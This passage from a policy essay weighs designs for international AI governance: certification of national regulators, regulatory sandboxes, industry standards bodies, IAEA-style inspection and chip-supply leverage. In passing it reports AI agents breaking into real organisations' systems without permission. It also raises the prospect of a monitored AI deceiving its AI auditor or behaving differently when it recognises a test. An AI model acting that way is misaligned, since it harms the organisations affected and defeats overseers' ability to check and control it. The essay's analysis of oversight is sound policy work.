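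The international body Trager describes could require states to ban models that pose severe biological risks, make companies submit to outside safety tests, and ensure that AI systems develop their successors only under strict supervision, with a way to halt the work. He points out that laws are public, so nobody would have to send inspectors to California to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents.

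Enforcement is harder to check than legislation. A state could copy the standards into law but give its regulator too few staff and no computers. The FATF therefore also assesses results, using 11 outcomes such as whether authorities stop illicit money. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) notes that countries still apply the FATF's standards with varying effectiveness. Criminals can choose the country with the weakest enforcement, and an AI developer could do the same.

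#### What sandbox records could add

A certifier needs to know whether a regulator can find flaws and whether it acts on them, and a sandbox file contains direct evidence of both. The hospital's file, for example, would record the halt in week nine and the new test after the repair. If a regulator's files record 50 trials without a halt or failed test, either the regulator was very lucky or it did not look hard for flaws.

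Because companies volunteer for sandboxes, a certifier would learn little from sandbox files about how the regulator treats a company that refuses to cooperate, and would need enforcement records for that. It might also have trouble seeing the files, since EU law lets companies keep exit reports from the public. States could make access to the full reports a condition of certification.

A certifier could test the regulators as well. Medical laboratories regularly receive samples whose contents an outside body already knows, and the certifier could send regulators AI controls with known flaws in the same way. With 20 planted flaws, a regulator that finds 18 could have a true detection rate anywhere from roughly 68% to 99%, while one that finds 10 could have a rate from 27% to 73%. The test separates these two fairly well, but the certifier would need many more flaws to tell a regulator that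 finds 18 from one that finds 15. Officials may try harder than usual if they know a test is coming, so the flawed controls should arrive as ordinary applications.

Small countries may not be able to afford a capable AI regulator. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international body could monitor companies directly when a state asks it to. The body would then need inspectors, but only ones invited by the host government. In his later article, Trager also proposes that the body collect data from the companies that supply computing power to frontier developers, which would help it notice a large training run that a national regulator had missed or ignored.

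### A network for joint testing

A network requires the least of its members. They don't promise to refrain from anything, so nobody has to search for violations. They only need to agree on what to measure and how, share enough information to explain their differences, and train people. The 2024 pilot by three AI security institutes showed that this can work between friendly governments.

The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* describes such institutes as future nodes of an international network, and cites the internet as a system that needs no central authority. It also warns that testing models is only part of the work, because the institutes would have to share incident reports and deal with privacy, cybersecurity and public oversight. Sandboxes with real users produce evidence on several of these matters that laboratory tests can't.

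Electrical goods offer a precedent for going further. Under schemes run by the International Electrotechnical Commission, testing bodies review one another's work and countries may not repeat tests, according to Trager and colleagues. Step 3 of the path to an agency requires the same arrangement. But an AI system, unlike a kettle, can change after it is sold, and its test result would have to expire whenever it did.

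Krawec recommends an international research programme on verification, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, which could develop standards that inspectors would later use. A certifier would also need agreed tests before it could define what a good regulator should do. Governments could therefore start a network without deciding whether they want one of the stronger designs. The risk is that they stop there, with a network that could report that a model is dangerous but would have to rely on national governments to keep it off the market.

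#### The industry's own standards body

A standards body that AI companies are planning could do part of this work. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers.

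Other details are less certain. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites unnamed sources who said the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted the federal government to oversee the body.

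Without that oversight, the body would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which a federal agency supervises. An AI developer could presumably leave a voluntary body whose tests it disliked. The three companies know more about frontier models than any government does, and they could agree on common tests faster than 20 states could. But they would be setting the standards for their own products, and foreign regulators would want to see the failed tests as well as the passed ones.

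The plan also differs from what Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed a few months earlier. According to Tech Policy Press, he wanted mandatory outside testing of all models above a computing threshold, backed by revenue-based fines and legal power to block a release. An international certifier could assess a national system like that, but it could do much less with a private body that answers only to its members.

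### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that AI is too different from nuclear technology for IAEA-style safeguards to work. Nuclear weapons require special materials that leave traces inspectors can measure. AI is mostly software, has many ordinary uses, and spreads easily once a model is published.

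The usual reply is that training a frontier model has a physical bottleneck, because it takes many thousands of advanced chips that only a few factories can make. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips from those factories. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, and still argues that verification may be workable.

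This reply is fairly convincing for training but much less so for use because, as Trager and colleagues point out, running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Once a dangerous model has leaked, tracking large groups of chips won't reveal everyone who uses it, so an inspectorate would have to prevent the leak.

Afina and Lewis also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. In 2026, however, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations without permission. This is evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but not that the consequences would be catastrophic. Governments founded the IAEA after seeing what a nuclear bomb could do to a city. They have no comparable experience with AI, and experts still disagree about the danger.

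The alternatives that Afina and Lewis prefer could make more use of sandboxes. They suggest releasing AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments, much as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. They also recommend an international body that collects evidence, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and international standards that experts revise regularly.

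#### Enforcement depends on powerful states

Akash Wasil, a policy researcher, accepts that inspectors can provide valuable information but doubts that this is enough. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security agreements for lessons on AI. Wasil's shorter article, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), discusses three countries where inspectors' powers reached their limits.

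Whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme. The IAEA then investigated and reported Iran to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, and Iran eventually accepted extensive inspections under a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States left the deal two years later, which badly weakened it.

In 2021 the members of the international chemical weapons inspectorate suspended some of Syria's rights because it had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia supported Syria in the Security Council, where it has a veto, and the Council took no stronger action. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. According to Wasil, the inspectorate did not open an official investigation.

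Iran has since become a stronger example. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors lost access to the damaged ones. PBS reported that five months later the IAEA told its members it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about nuclear material Iran had previously declared there. In February 2026 the IAEA noticed on commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly visiting a tunnel complex where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked to go in (IAEA 2026). According to Newsday, the agency said that without access it could not confirm what was happening at the sites.

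The same could happen with data centres. A satellite image can show a large building with cooling equipment and a power line, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers. If inspectors had to leave for five months, a state could move thousands of chips or complete several training runs, and nobody could fully reconstruct what had happened.

A certifier avoids part of Wasil's objection because it doesn't need the Security Council to act. Each member can close its own market to a state that fails the assessment. But states with large markets can also protect their friends. If the United States or China failed, the other members would have to decide whether they could afford to stop trading AI with it.

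#### The time available to react

The IAEA has some time to respond because a state needs time to turn nuclear material into a bomb. Even for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a usable form, the agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month. Brundage writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the equivalent period in AI might be hours, minutes or even seconds for some kinds of change. He isn't sure, and thinks the most dangerous activities could also take months.

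Annual visits would be too infrequent to police systems that can be changed in an afternoon. Brundage suggests that trustworthy AI auditors could monitor continuously in place of human inspectors. But an AI auditor is itself an AI control, so someone would have to test whether it misses violations, whether the system it monitors can deceive it, and whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. A sandbox is a suitable place for these tests, but states that distrust each other would also have to agree on who builds the auditor.

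### What would make governments and companies accept a body

Market access is the best-tested incentive, having been used in aviation and finance. Trager and colleagues propose that states refuse AI products from uncertified countries, including products with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chain, and suggest making this refusal a condition of certification. Punishment would then be the default, so governments would need political will to spare a rule-breaker, rather than to punish one as they usually do. The drawback is that if one very large market left, others might follow.

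Trager and colleagues cite a study, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, which found that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims. Its title suggests that most treaties do not. Companies would be attracted by facing one set of tests instead of many. This would work only if regulators stopped repeating each other's tests, and sandboxes have not yet shown that regulators will.

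A few countries could also apply pressure through the chip supply. In Trager's plan, the Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, Germany optical parts, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan chipmaking materials. Belfield relies on the same pressure, which would probably be strong for a few years.

How long this leverage would last is disputed. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of the United States tightening its controls on advanced chips. Making phone chips is still far from making enough AI chips to train a frontier model. But a state that makes its own chips is harder to pressure, and foreign inspectors can no longer count its chips at a factory in another country. Using this leverage too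 often could push more states to make their own chips and so weaken the best method of verification.

Baker and colleagues describe how exporting countries could replace some of their blanket bans on chip exports with rules against particular uses, if buyers could prove how they were using the chips. Buyers would get chips they can't get now, and manufacturers could sell more. A joint sandbox could test this with one shipment to one data centre.

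Protecting secrets may be the hardest part for both governments and companies. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, and AI developers would fear that foreign inspectors might do the same with theirs. In their scheme, only national regulators would see a company's models. Krawec would keep hardware lists confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. Baker and colleagues also worry about the power that monitoring equipment gives whoever controls it. If a device can switch off a rival's chips, they want its use to require approval from several parties.

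A state that shares less has to rely more on the honesty of others. An inspectorate would reveal the most to outsiders, so it is the hardest to agree on. A certifier could start with public laws and sandbox reports, then ask for data from cloud companies, which already know which customers rent thousands of chips for months at a time. The companies could hand over these records without letting anyone into a laboratory.
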